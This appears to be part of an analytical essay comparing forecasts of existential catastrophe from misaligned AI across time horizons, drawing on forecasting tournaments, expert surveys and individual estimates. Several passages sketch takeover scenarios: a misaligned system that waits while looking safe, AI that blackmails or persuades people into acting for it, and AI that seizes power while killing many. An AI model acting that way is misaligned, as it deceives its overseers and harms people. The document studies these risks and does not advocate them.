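Carlsmith's definitions would also work poorly over a much longer horizon. Whether a system counts as an APS system depends on which tasks bring power in today's world, and he acknowledges that these could change dramatically as society and technology change. He told Garfinkel that he had deliberately tied the definition to the present, to allow for a future in which everyone has much better defences and an APS system gains little by seeking power. This is already a complication by 2070, and by 2300 a system that meets the definition might pose no real threat, in which case the first premise would no longer identify the technology that people should worry about.

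These are good reasons to keep 2070 as the date for a detailed forecast, but they don't justify treating the years after it as safe. A forecaster could keep the date and add a second estimate: the probability that, if no catastrophe has occurred by 2070, the world is stable enough for the risk to stay low. The second estimate would be much harder to check, because a misaligned system that is waiting for an opportunity to act can look exactly like a safe one.

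## What forecasters answer at different horizons

Most published estimates of AI risk give a probability for only one date, but in a few studies forecasters gave probabilities for several. Their answers help show whether they expect the danger to peak soon after powerful AI arrives or to continue for centuries. None of these studies covers exactly the event in Carlsmith's argument, the permanent disempowerment of humanity by misaligned AI. Most cover deaths, which are easier to define and count.

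### Risk by 2030, 2050 and 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, whose good record comes mainly from short-range questions, and 80 experts, including about 30 on AI. Over four stages, they made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. The institute gave prizes for good written explanations.

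Hadshar and the institute wrote up the AI forecasts. In the table, a catastrophe means that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means that AI reduces the population below 5,000. The first three columns of figures give each group's median. The last three give the average yearly increase in percentage points, counting eight years from the tournament to the end of 2030.

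| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Per year to 2030 | Per year, 2030–2050 | Per year, 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.001 | 0.036 | 0.028 |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 0.00001 | 0.0015 | 0.007 |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | 0.002 | 0.054 | 0.038 |

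In three of the four rows, the yearly increase is tiny before 2030, highest between 2030 and 2050, and somewhat lower after that. More than half of the total risk still comes after 2050 because that period is so long. A forecast that stopped at 2050 would leave out 58% of the experts' catastrophe risk for this century. The exception is the superforecasters' extinction estimate, where the yearly increase keeps growing and 92% of the risk comes after 2050.

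A straight line between the 2050 and 2100 figures puts the chance of extinction by 2070, Carlsmith's date, at roughly 1.9% for the median expert and 0.17% for the median superforecaster. On these estimates, moving the cutoff to 2100 multiplies the experts' figure by 1.6 and the superforecasters' by 2.2. If Carlsmith's 5.1% grew by the experts' factor, it would be about 8% by 2100.

These calculations are approximate, because the difference between two medians isn't necessarily the median individual increase. Suppose three people put the risk by 2050 at 0%, 2% and 4%, and the risk by 2100 at 8%, 3% and 4%, respectively. The median rises by two points, from 2% to 4%, but the median individual increase is only one point. Some answers were also careless. One participant later recalled a forecaster who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. A few mistakes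 like that usually have little effect on a median.

Forecasts of extinction also rise faster than forecasts of catastrophe as the horizon lengthens. The superforecasters' extinction figure is 1% of their catastrophe figure by 2030, about 4% by 2050 and more than 16% by 2100. Some participants argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach them. If so, extinction would probably take much longer than a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and an early cutoff would leave out more of the extinction risk. The experts' extinction figure is closer to their catastrophe figure, at 22% of it by 2050 and 25% by 2100.

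Participants also had different incentives for near and distant dates. Nobody could wait until 2100 to reward the best forecasters, so for dates after 2030 the institute used "reciprocal scoring", in which each participant predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say and was scored on accuracy. The people who did this best gave lower estimates and placed more of the risk late in the century. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the extinction estimate was 44 times higher for 2100 than for 2050 (0.088% compared with 0.002%), while among all superforecasters it was about 13 times higher. This may mean that better forecasters expect a later danger, but the superforecasters' advantage at reciprocal scoring came from predicting one another, and they are a fairly small group who often discuss forecasts together.

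### If AGI arrives by 2070

Risk can rise between 2050 and 2100 because AGI has more time to arrive or more time to do harm after arriving. After the tournament, the institute asked some participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that changes the world as profoundly. It also asked them to assume "transformative AI", defined as AI in a world where global output has grown by more than 15% in a year.

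The tournament's last date was 2100, as Karger explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The later survey added 2200. The table shows the median forecasts of 78 superforecasters and of 21 to 23 experts.

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100, with no assumption about arrival | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
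| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| Extinction by 2100, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2200, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

Extending the horizon from 2100 to 2200 triples the superforecasters' estimate, even though they are assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. Two thirds of their risk by 2200 comes after 2100, at least thirty years after AGI arrives, so they seem to expect either a long lag or a recurring risk. The experts' estimate for AGI rises by only a sixth, which fits a danger that is mostly over within a few decades. Their estimate for transformative AI fits that less well, since two of its five percentage points come after 2100.

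This evidence is weaker because, according to Hadshar, the follow-up question asked for the probability of "human extinction" without saying that AI had to cause it. Respondents had been discussing AI and may have taken that for granted. If they read the question literally, some of the increase by 2200 comes from the added century of risk from other causes, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Assuming AGI may also have had no real effect on the estimates, because the superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes by 2100 was already 1% in the tournament.

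If respondents meant extinction by AI, the superforecasters' figures imply that they put the probability of AGI by 2070 at no more than about 23% (0.225 divided by 1). The Forecasting Research Institute later checked 38 of the tournament's short-range questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all.

Superforecasters now expect AGI much sooner. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), their median probability of AGI before 2100 was 80%, and their median arrival year, assuming AGI arrives by then, was 2047. This implies about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047. The two surveys define AGI differently, so their timelines aren't exactly comparable. But a superforecaster who adopted the newer timelines without changing their view of how dangerous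 AGI is would give a higher risk for any date this century.

### Slow and rapid progress in 2026

The newer timelines come from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy (Tetlock and Karger, 2025). The institute also surveys superforecasters and members of the public.

In May and June 2026 the institute asked the panel about the tournament's three dates, again defining a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. This time it asked for separate estimates for slow and rapid progress. If progress is slow, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant. If it is rapid, AI matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical work by then. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these expert medians:

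| AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress up to 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress up to 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid estimate divided by slow estimate | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |

The experts seem to think that rapid progress makes AI more dangerous as well as earlier. With a 2100 cutoff, their risk estimate is still five times as high for rapid progress as for slow progress, and the gap in percentage points is twice as large as with a 2050 cutoff. If slow progress only postponed the danger by a decade or two, the two estimates should move closer together at later cutoffs, because the slow scenario would have time to catch up. The experts' written reasons also support this interpretation, since optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

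Another explanation is that slow progress up to 2030 would make some experts doubt that very capable AI will arrive this century. That probably accounts for part of the difference, but the effect would have to be very strong to account for all of it, because the median expert on the same panel gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100.

In both scenarios, half of the risk by 2100 comes after 2050. The experts' estimates for rapid progress are close to the 5% and 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022 without assuming any particular speed of progress. The two groups contain different people, so this comparison doesn't show that experts have become less worried about AI.

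The superforecasters' low estimates in the tournament came from doubts about very large disasters. When the institute asked about a much smaller event, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, their median probability by 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% for the experts. Both groups think that such an event, if it happens, has an even chance of happening by 2035.

### When each person sees only one date

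Forecasters asked for estimates for 2030, 2050 and 2100 will almost certainly notice that the numbers should rise. It's less clear whether people take the date into account when they see only one. Surveys of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts test this.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Grace ran another survey in 2024 but said in *FAQ*, a later explanation of the methods, that its results were still to come.

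Each researcher answered one of three versions of a question about AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so differences between the groups should come from the wording or from chance.

| Version of the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
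| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Removing the 100-year limit did not change the median but raised the mean by 1.8 percentage points. Given the sample sizes and the spread of answers, the 95% confidence interval for that increase runs from about −0.3 to 3.9 points, so the data are compatible with either no effect or a modest one.

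A small effect could be reasonable. The researchers' combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Someone who expects this and thinks the danger comes soon after would see little additional risk after 2123, but anyone who expects a constant yearly risk should give a much higher answer without the limit. The result is therefore some evidence that most respondents weren't thinking of a risk that recurs forever, although they may not have thought about the date at all.

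The answers to the third version of the question give reason to suspect the less flattering explanation. Losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so its probability can't be higher than the probability for all of them. Yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice as high and the mean was 3.2 percentage points higher, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The 2022 survey found the same pattern in much smaller groups. Mentioning a specific cause changed the answers more than removing the time limit did.

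Nearly all the respondents also answered a question that asked them to assume human-level AI will exist and to divide 100% among possible long-run outcomes for humanity. The mean for "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction was 9%. Because this question had no time limit and assumed the technology would arrive, the answers should have been higher than those to the 100-year question, but the mean was more than five points lower. Respondents may have given each outcome less because they had to divide 100% among several.

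The researchers responded strongly to dates in other parts of the survey. About 300 of them estimated the chance that technological progress would become dramatically faster after human-level AI arrived. The median was 20% for two years after arrival and 80% for thirty years. The median chance of AI vastly better than humans at all professions rose from 10% to 60% between the same two horizons. People can distinguish between horizons when they compare them directly, so the weak response to the 100-year limit may come partly from each researcher seeing only one version of the question.

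Forecasts also depend on whether a question fixes the year or the probability. Grace and colleagues gave some respondents fixed years and asked for probabilities, and gave others fixed probabilities and asked for years. The first group put an even chance of human-level AI 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away. Carlsmith fixed the year and estimated the probability. If the same tendency affects risk estimates, people might give a lower risk by 2070 when asked for it directly than their answers would imply if they were asked when the risk will reach 5%.

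I therefore put little weight on comparisons between two surveys that used different horizons and different people. A difference of a few percentage points could easily come from the wording. Grace points out that the 100-year version still supports a minimum. If the median researcher sees a 5% risk within a century, their estimate for all time should be at least 5%.

### A thousand-year horizon

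In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which 22 people with opposing views worked together to find out why the tournament's participants had disagreed so much. The "concerned" group consisted of 11 domain experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism community. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

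*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that forecasters concerned about AI risk and sceptics barely changed their estimates. The median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 25% to 20% in the concerned group and from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. The groups also looked for events before 2030 that might bring their estimates closer, but one of the best they found would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair.

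The two groups agreed much more about the next thousand years. The institute asked about a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI or by people using it: extinction, the loss of half the human population, or very low well-being. The concerned group put the chance of at least one of these at 40%, and the sceptics at 30%. The table shows when they expected such an outcome.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics | Concerned, points per year | Sceptics, points per year |
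|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| None of these outcomes in 1,000 years | 60% | 70% | | |

The concerned group expects high risk this century and very little afterwards. Almost nine tenths of its estimated risk through 3023 comes before 2100, so moving the cutoff from 2100 to 3023 hardly changes its estimate. The sceptics expect about the same annual risk in the 22nd century as in the 21st, then a much lower annual risk for a very long time. Less than a fifth of their estimated risk through 3023 comes before 2100.

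The sceptics' medians also show the problem with combining medians from different questions. Their medians for the three periods add up to 39.6%, and their median for no bad outcome is 70%, which makes 109.6% in total. The 30% figure comes from subtracting that 70% from 100%. The two groups could therefore be even closer than 40% and 30%, or the sceptics' figures for the separate periods could be too high.

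### Longer horizon or wider outcomes

The question about the next thousand years both extended the horizon and widened the list of outcomes, so the answers don't show that the groups agree about existential risk when they look far enough ahead. The institute also asked about the wider list before 2100, which makes it possible to separate the two changes.

| Question | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
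|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 19.9 |
| Any of the wider outcomes before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27.4 |
| Any of the wider outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 |

Widening the range of outcomes reduces the ratio between the forecasts from 167 to 4.6 before the horizon changes, so by that measure it accounts for most of the agreement. But it also increases the gap in percentage points, and only the longer horizon narrows that gap. The ratio seems more informative here, because a forecast of 0.12% can be at most 0.12 points too high but could be too low by a factor of a hundred.

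The full report includes separate estimates for extinction by 2100. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would cause extinction intentionally, 3% that it would do so by accident and 0.5% that people would use AI to do it. The sceptics gave 0.02%, 0.01% and 0.03%. Nobody asked the groups about extinction alone by 2200 or 3023, so their agreement about risk over a thousand years may not extend to extinction alone.

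The sceptics worry mainly about other outcomes. For this century, they gave their highest probability, 4%, to people using AI to make life miserable, for example through a surveillance state. They gave 2.5% to AI lowering well-being without anyone intending it, and 1% to the population falling by half. The definitions don't require any of these outcomes to be permanent, so a terrible century followed by recovery could count, and several could occur over a thousand years. Carlsmith's estimate would exclude both a temporary catastrophe like that and a surveillance state that people had created deliberately.

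The narrower question leaves out some existential catastrophes. Rosenberg and colleagues counted only human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with the population below one million or annual world output below $1 trillion. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that this covers only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expects from AI takeover. In one case he described, AI systems kill hundreds of millions or billions of people while seizing power, but many others survive. The AI systems then control nearly all resources and leave people a tiny share, which could still support an enormous population. Humanity would have lost control of its future, but this would not count as a collapse because population and output would both stay above the thresholds.

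At least one participant had noticed the same gap. This person's estimate, the highest in the study, fell from 65% to 55% after they gave more weight to takeovers that leave people alive. The change concerned what counts as a catastrophe, so it isn't evidence that the participant had become less worried about losing control to AI. The tournament's catastrophe and extinction questions would also miss a takeover in which people lost power peacefully and few of them died.

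Under the million-year test, a collapse has to begin before 2100 but can finish long afterwards. One sceptic at first overlooked this. Realising that a collapse this century would count even if the last people died in 2120 or 2220 helped to raise the sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to 0.3%, before other considerations lowered it to 0.2%. The timing of the later steps would matter much more under Carlsmith's rule, which requires disempowerment to be complete by the cutoff.

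### Why the sceptics expect a later danger

The two groups hardly disagree about whether powerful AI, which the institute defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, will arrive this century. The concerned group's median probability by 2100 was 88%, and the sceptics' was 90%. Dividing each group's risk estimate by these probabilities barely changes it, so almost all of their disagreement about risk by 2100 is about what powerful AI will do and how soon it will do it.

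Their expectations for the period after arrival are very different. The institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three of the 11 sceptics answering "never". These dates show how long the sceptics expect people to stay in charge after AI has overtaken them at most mental work. They are not forecasts of a catastrophe, because some participants thought the change might be good.

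One of the sceptics' reasons is that the last 5% of tasks could cause long delays. Self-driving cars could handle most situations years before they could handle nearly all of them, and the sceptics expect other important work to follow the same pattern. They also think AI needs physical abilities to gain control of resources, and that robots will improve more slowly than software. Even if the technology works, companies may take decades to adopt it. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being in wide use, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

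The groups' economic forecasts reflect this too. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. The highest forecast among the sceptics was below the lowest in the concerned group.

The concerned participants thought that human-level AI would quickly speed up further AI research, so dangerous superintelligence could follow soon after powerful AI. They also doubted that an AI would need robots, because it could pay, persuade or blackmail people into acting for it. On this view, most of the obstacles the sceptics raised would delay the danger by years at most.

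Superforecasters in the tournament badly underestimated the speed of AI progress, so events since 2023 count against some of the sceptics' views about it. Those events are weaker evidence against the view that institutions and physical industry will change slowly, which is the main reason the sceptics place most of the risk after 2100. A sceptic could accept that powerful AI will arrive in 2030 and still expect the worst outcomes to take a century or more.

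One sceptic said that asking about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century would be a very different question, because AGI would take time to arrive, more time to become misaligned and a long time to kill everyone. Another asked why an AI that could live indefinitely would hurry. This sceptic suggested that it might sterilise people slowly instead of attacking them, and that forecasters might picture a quick attack only because they are used to thinking in human lifetimes. The moderator replied that even an immortal AI would lose out by waiting, because more resources become unreachable every year as the universe expands, and people might build a rival AI in the meantime. A third participant agreed that an AI would want those resources quickly, but thought this was a reason for it to leave Earth, since almost everything it could use is somewhere else.

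## Other ways to set the horizon

Carlsmith used a single date, 2070, for both the arrival of APS systems and the catastrophe. Others have set two separate dates, counted from the arrival of powerful AI, looked a round number of years ahead, or named no date. Each approach covers a different set of catastrophes.

The last column of the table gives an invented forecaster's answer to each kind of question, to show how much the question's design alone can matter. The forecaster gives APS systems a 60% chance of arriving in 2035, 20% in 2065 and 10% in 2090, which leaves a 10% chance that they never arrive. Whenever they arrive, the forecaster gives them a 10% chance of eventually causing an existential catastrophe. Half of those catastrophes would be complete within 15 years of arrival, half of the rest within the next 15, and so on.

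| Horizon | What it counts | What it leaves out | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2070 for both arrival and catastrophe | Catastrophes complete by 2070 | Late arrivals and slow catastrophes | 5.2% |
| Catastrophe by 2200, if arrival is by 2070 | Nearly all catastrophes from systems that arrive by 2070 | Later arrivals, and the chance of no arrival by 2070 | 10.0% |
| Catastrophe at any time, if arrival is by 2070 | All catastrophes from systems that arrive by 2070 | The same | 10.0% |
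| Ten years from arrival | Fast catastrophes, whatever the year of arrival | Slow catastrophes, and the chance of no arrival | 3.7% |
| The next 100 years, from 2026 | Catastrophes complete by 2126 | Anything later | 8.6% |
| "The not-too-distant future" | Depends on the reader | Depends on the reader | 3.0% if it means 2050, 7.7% if it means 2100 |
| No date | Every catastrophe | Any information about when | 9.0% |

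The same forecaster, with the same beliefs, gives answers ranging from 3% to 10%, depending on the question. Two of these answers are higher than the one for all of time because their questions assume that the systems arrive. Two people's estimates are therefore comparable only if they cover the same event, make the same assumption about the systems' arrival and use the same end point.

### Separate dates for arrival and catastrophe

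The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters about Carlsmith's six premises in 2022 and reopened the questions in May 2023. Carlsmith compared their answers with his own in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The superforecasters gave the first three premises probabilities of 80%, 90% and 58%, which were higher than his, and the last three 25%, 5% and 40%, which were much lower. Their median probability of a catastrophe by 2070 was 1%.

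Good Judgment also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), with one date for its arrival and a later one for a catastrophe. The superforecasters gave a 40% chance that AGI would exist by 2070. If it did, they gave a 6% chance that by 2200 humanity would go extinct or lose most of its potential because people had lost control of AGI. Multiplying the two gives a 2.4% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and such a catastrophe follows by 2200.

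The difference of 1.4 percentage points between the 1% and the 2.4% doesn't show how much risk the 130 extra years add, because the two figures also cover different systems. A catastrophe caused by APS systems in a world without AGI would count towards the 1% but not the 2.4%. The superforecasters gave APS systems an 80% chance of arriving by 2070, and AGI a 40% chance. Carlsmith notes that both can be right because the definitions differ, but he leaves open whether they differ enough to justify such a large gap. Definitions can matter that much. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI researchers' median forecasts moved by more than 69 years when the question was about the full automation of labour instead of machines that can do most human jobs.

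The outcomes also differ, since the 1% is the probability that all six of Carlsmith's premises are true, while the AGI question covers any loss of control that ruins humanity's future. Carlsmith's last premise is a particular difficulty because the superforecasters gave only a 40% chance that the permanent disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe, whereas he gave 95%. He regards the question as largely one of ethics. Forecasters answering the AGI question had to make that judgement without a separate step for it.

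Multiplying medians can also give unreliable estimates. The superforecasters' medians for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave when asked directly. The 2.4%, a product of two medians, could be wrong by a similar factor.

If every catastrophe in the 1% happened in a world with AGI by 2070, the risk by 2070 given AGI would be 2.5% (1% divided by 40%). That is a rough upper limit, so at least 3.5 of the 6 percentage points would have to come from later years, other kinds of loss of control, or inconsistent answers. The forecasts don't show how to divide those points among the three sources.

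Setting one date for AI's arrival and a later one for the harm helps compare people who disagree about timelines, because the arrival date becomes part of the assumption and even systems that arrive in 2069 have 130 years in which to do harm. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070 in the survey that followed the 2022 tournament. Multiplying that by their 3% chance of extinction by 2200 given AGI yields 0.4%, a sixth of Good Judgment's 2.4%. Different timelines account for a factor of about three and different estimates of the danger for a factor of two, though the tournament's question covered only extinction.

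As a test of forecasting skill, the design is nearly useless, because nobody who answered will be alive in 2200.

### An arrival date and no deadline for catastrophe

In 2022 the Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its beliefs about AI. One belief was that if someone developed AGI by 2070, there was a 15% chance that humanity would go extinct or drastically curtail its potential through loss of control of AGI. This estimate has no deadline for the catastrophe. AGI has the same definition as in the tournament's follow-up survey, with "cheap" meaning $25 an hour or less.

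Nick Beckstead, who worked there, gave the figure as his personal estimate and described it as fair betting odds. FTX soon filed for bankruptcy, and Beckstead thought it very unlikely that anyone would receive a prize. In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest, with $225,000 in prizes, that again set an arrival date of 2070 and no catastrophe date.

This design suits a funder because it counts slow catastrophes as well as fast ones. The Future Fund said that moving its 15% estimate down to 7% or up to 35% would significantly alter its thinking and would win $500,000. But a funder would also need an estimate for systems that arrive after 2070. Beckstead gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2043 and 60% by 2100, so he put a good deal of probability on it arriving after the question's 2070 cutoff.

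Hadshar converted the 15% into a figure to compare with Carlsmith's 5%. She assumed that the probability of AGI rises linearly from 20% in 2043 to 60% in 2100. That makes it 39% in 2070, and 39% of 15% is 5.8%. Her table dates this figure 2070, but it is the chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and a catastrophe follows at any time, so a catastrophe in 2150 could count.

The difference is large enough to reverse the comparison with Carlsmith's estimate. If arrivals before 2043 are also spread evenly, and half of the remaining catastrophes are complete every 15 years, 3.7% would be complete by 2070, which is less than his estimate. If half are complete every two years, the figure is 5.5%, which is more. Beckstead thought Carlsmith's total was perhaps somewhat low.

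In 2022, 11 forecasters from the group Samotsvety answered a version of the Future Fund's question, giving a 38% chance of existential catastrophe from AI if AGI arrived by 2070. They also gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. The same people answered both questions, so the gap can't come from differences between forecasters.

Unlike the 25%, the 38% assumes that AGI arrives, sets no deadline for the catastrophe, and includes existential catastrophes other than takeover, such as those caused by people misusing AI. The assumption about arrival could explain most of the gap. Samotsvety gave AGI a 73% chance of arriving by 2100, which implies a takeover risk by then, given AGI, of at most about 34% (25 divided by 73). The missing deadline, the earlier arrival and the wider outcome may therefore explain as little as four points of the gap.

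Five of the 11 forecasters had not been heavily involved in effective altruism before they joined. Their estimates, 23% and 14%, were much lower than the whole group's, but the ratio between the two was similar (1.6, compared with 1.5 for the whole group). The forecasters differed from one another by far more than either ratio, with answers to the AGI question ranging from 4% to 98%.

Samotsvety's 38% isn't directly comparable to Beckstead's 15% either. Both estimates assume AGI by 2070 and set no deadline for the catastrophe, but Beckstead counted only loss of control, and Samotsvety didn't give a separate figure for that outcome.

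### A window that opens when powerful AI arrives

In 2023 Paul Christiano tried to clear up confusion about his views by answering several versions of the question at once. He defined powerful AI as AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete, and started the clock when people build it:

- Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within ten years: 46%.
- Most humans die within ten years: 20%.
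- AI takes over: 22%, made up of 15% for systems that people build and 7% for systems that AI builds later.

Christiano gave no time window for his takeover estimate, but when a reader asked, he said that almost all of the takeover risk fell within the same ten years. Of the three estimates, this one covers the event most similar to Carlsmith's. The 46% estimate is more than twice as high because it also covers other ways of ruining the future with powerful AI.

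A window of this kind is probably the best way to compare how dangerous people think powerful AI is. Someone who expects it in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2080 can both say what they think will happen in the first ten years after it arrives. They still need to agree on what counts as powerful AI, and they may expect the world to be better prepared in 2080.

The ten-year window leaves out slow catastrophes. The invented forecaster expects 63% of the catastrophes that AI eventually causes to be complete only after the window ends. A policy to prevent the gradual loss of human influence would look almost worthless if judged by such a window.

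Converting the risk within a window after powerful AI arrives into the risk by a calendar year requires a forecast of when it will arrive. If Christiano's 22% assumes that people build powerful AI, and someone gives a 90% chance of that by 2060, the risk of takeover by 2070 is at least about 20%, since the full ten years will have passed. The chance that powerful AI arrives in the 2060s would add a little more. Christiano didn't intend his numbers to be this precise. He said that he might answer 50% one day and 33% or 66% on others, and told readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure.

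Metaculus has a similar question, *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024). In late October 2025, 142 forecasters put the chance at 2%, and in a 2026 reading, 168 forecasters put it at 1%. Both figures are far below Christiano's 20%, but the question covers a window half as long and counts only human extinction. Forecasters also have no scoring incentive to avoid wrongly predicting survival, because none of them would be alive to lose points.

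Another Metaculus question, *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022), gives some idea of how much a short window misses. It asks forecasters to assume this happens and predict when the last human will die. The median forecast from 66 people is 2046, with a quarter of the probability before late 2032 and a quarter after January 2101. A 2070 cutoff would therefore miss between a quarter and a half of this probability. If AGI arrived at the end of 2030, a window covering the next ten years would miss more than half.

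### The next hundred years

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord gave a 10% chance that AI which does not share human values would cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. His total for all causes was one in six. He used the same period for every threat, so threats as different as asteroids and AI can be ranked in one table. He gave engineered pathogens 3.3%, for instance, and nuclear war 0.1%. A common period works well for choosing between policies, and it doesn't require any assumption about when a technology will arrive.

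Ord's 10% estimate covers the hundred years to about 2120, though Carlsmith's list of public estimates gave the end date as 2100. The error matters little, because at a constant hazard rate the risk by 2100 would be 8.1%, and Ord meant his numbers to show only "the right order of magnitude" (quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*).

At the same constant rate, Ord's risk by 2070 would be 5.1%, the same as Carlsmith's 2021 figure. The two estimates could therefore express the same view, even though one is twice the other. They could also express very different views, because Ord's figure for 2070 would be close to 10% if he expected most of the danger before then, and might be 2% if he expected most of it in the early 22nd century. Only an estimate from Ord for 2070, or from Carlsmith for 2120, would show how far they agree.

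Some disagreements are too large for how the horizon is set to matter. Hadshar's table also includes an estimate by Fodor, a critic of Ord's book, for the same event and period as Ord's. Fodor's estimate is 0.0005%, lower than Ord's by a factor of 20,000.

A period that starts "now" moves every time someone repeats the estimate. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord distinguishes risks that people have raised or lowered since his book came out from risks that they merely understand better. With a moving period, an estimate can also change because it covers different years. If a forecaster says "10% in the next hundred years" in 2020 and again in 2050, the second estimate drops the thirty years that humanity has survived and adds thirty that the first didn't cover.

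A moving period can also hide a bad forecasting record. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a pattern, based on limited data, in which forecasters place AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever someone asks. Such forecasters can give the same answer to "in the next twenty years" for decades without looking wrong, whereas a forecast for a named year could be checked once that year arrived. Adding the date of the forecast solves the problem, since "the next hundred years, from 2020" is as definite as "by 2120".

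### The next ten years

The most widely reported estimate of 2026 covers a short period, the decade to September 2036. In September 2026, Anthropic's head of alignment science wrote on X that AI could kill all humans, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

News reports presented the time horizon differently. The Tom's Hardware headline that begins *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* goes on to give the ten-year period. The CBS News headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, gives no period. A week later, Brown (2026) wrote in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that people in the AI industry believe AI could exterminate humanity "within the decade". Some readers will take this to mean by the end of 2029.

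*Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes the original words but then restates them as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". Assuming a constant hazard rate, a 10% risk over ten years implies about 1% a year, while 10% by the end of 2030 implies about 2.4% a year. At the original rate, the risk by the end of 2030 would be 4.4%. Shendruk's main complaint is that no data support such numbers, and she is right that this one is a personal judgement. But readers can't assess even a personal judgement if a restatement cuts its period by more than half.

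If the researcher's estimate keeps its ten-year period, it can be compared with Metaculus' 1% for extinction within five years after AGI. If AGI arrived in November 2030, the median date on Metaculus, the five years would end in late 2035, less than a year before the researcher's ten years do. Both estimates are about extinction, so the tenfold difference mostly reflects disagreement about the danger rather than the time horizon, unless the researcher expects AGI much sooner.

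A ten-year period is useful for testing forecasts because most of the people involved should live to see the result, but humanity's survival would be only weak evidence about who was right. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance gives survival 90%, and someone who gives extinction 1% gives survival 99%. If humanity survives to 2036, the evidence favours the second person by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. Forecasts of earlier steps, such as the first trillion-dollar accident, would test the two views better.

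### Loose phrases and missing dates

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, restates Carlsmith's argument in more general terms. An appendix compares her claims with his premises and shows that she replaces "By 2070" with "the not-too-distant future". The vaguer horizon is reasonable because she reviews the evidence that AI systems will develop the wrong goals and seek power, and gives no probability of catastrophe. An experiment in which a system games its objective is relevant to her review whether dangerous systems arrive in 2040 or 2090.

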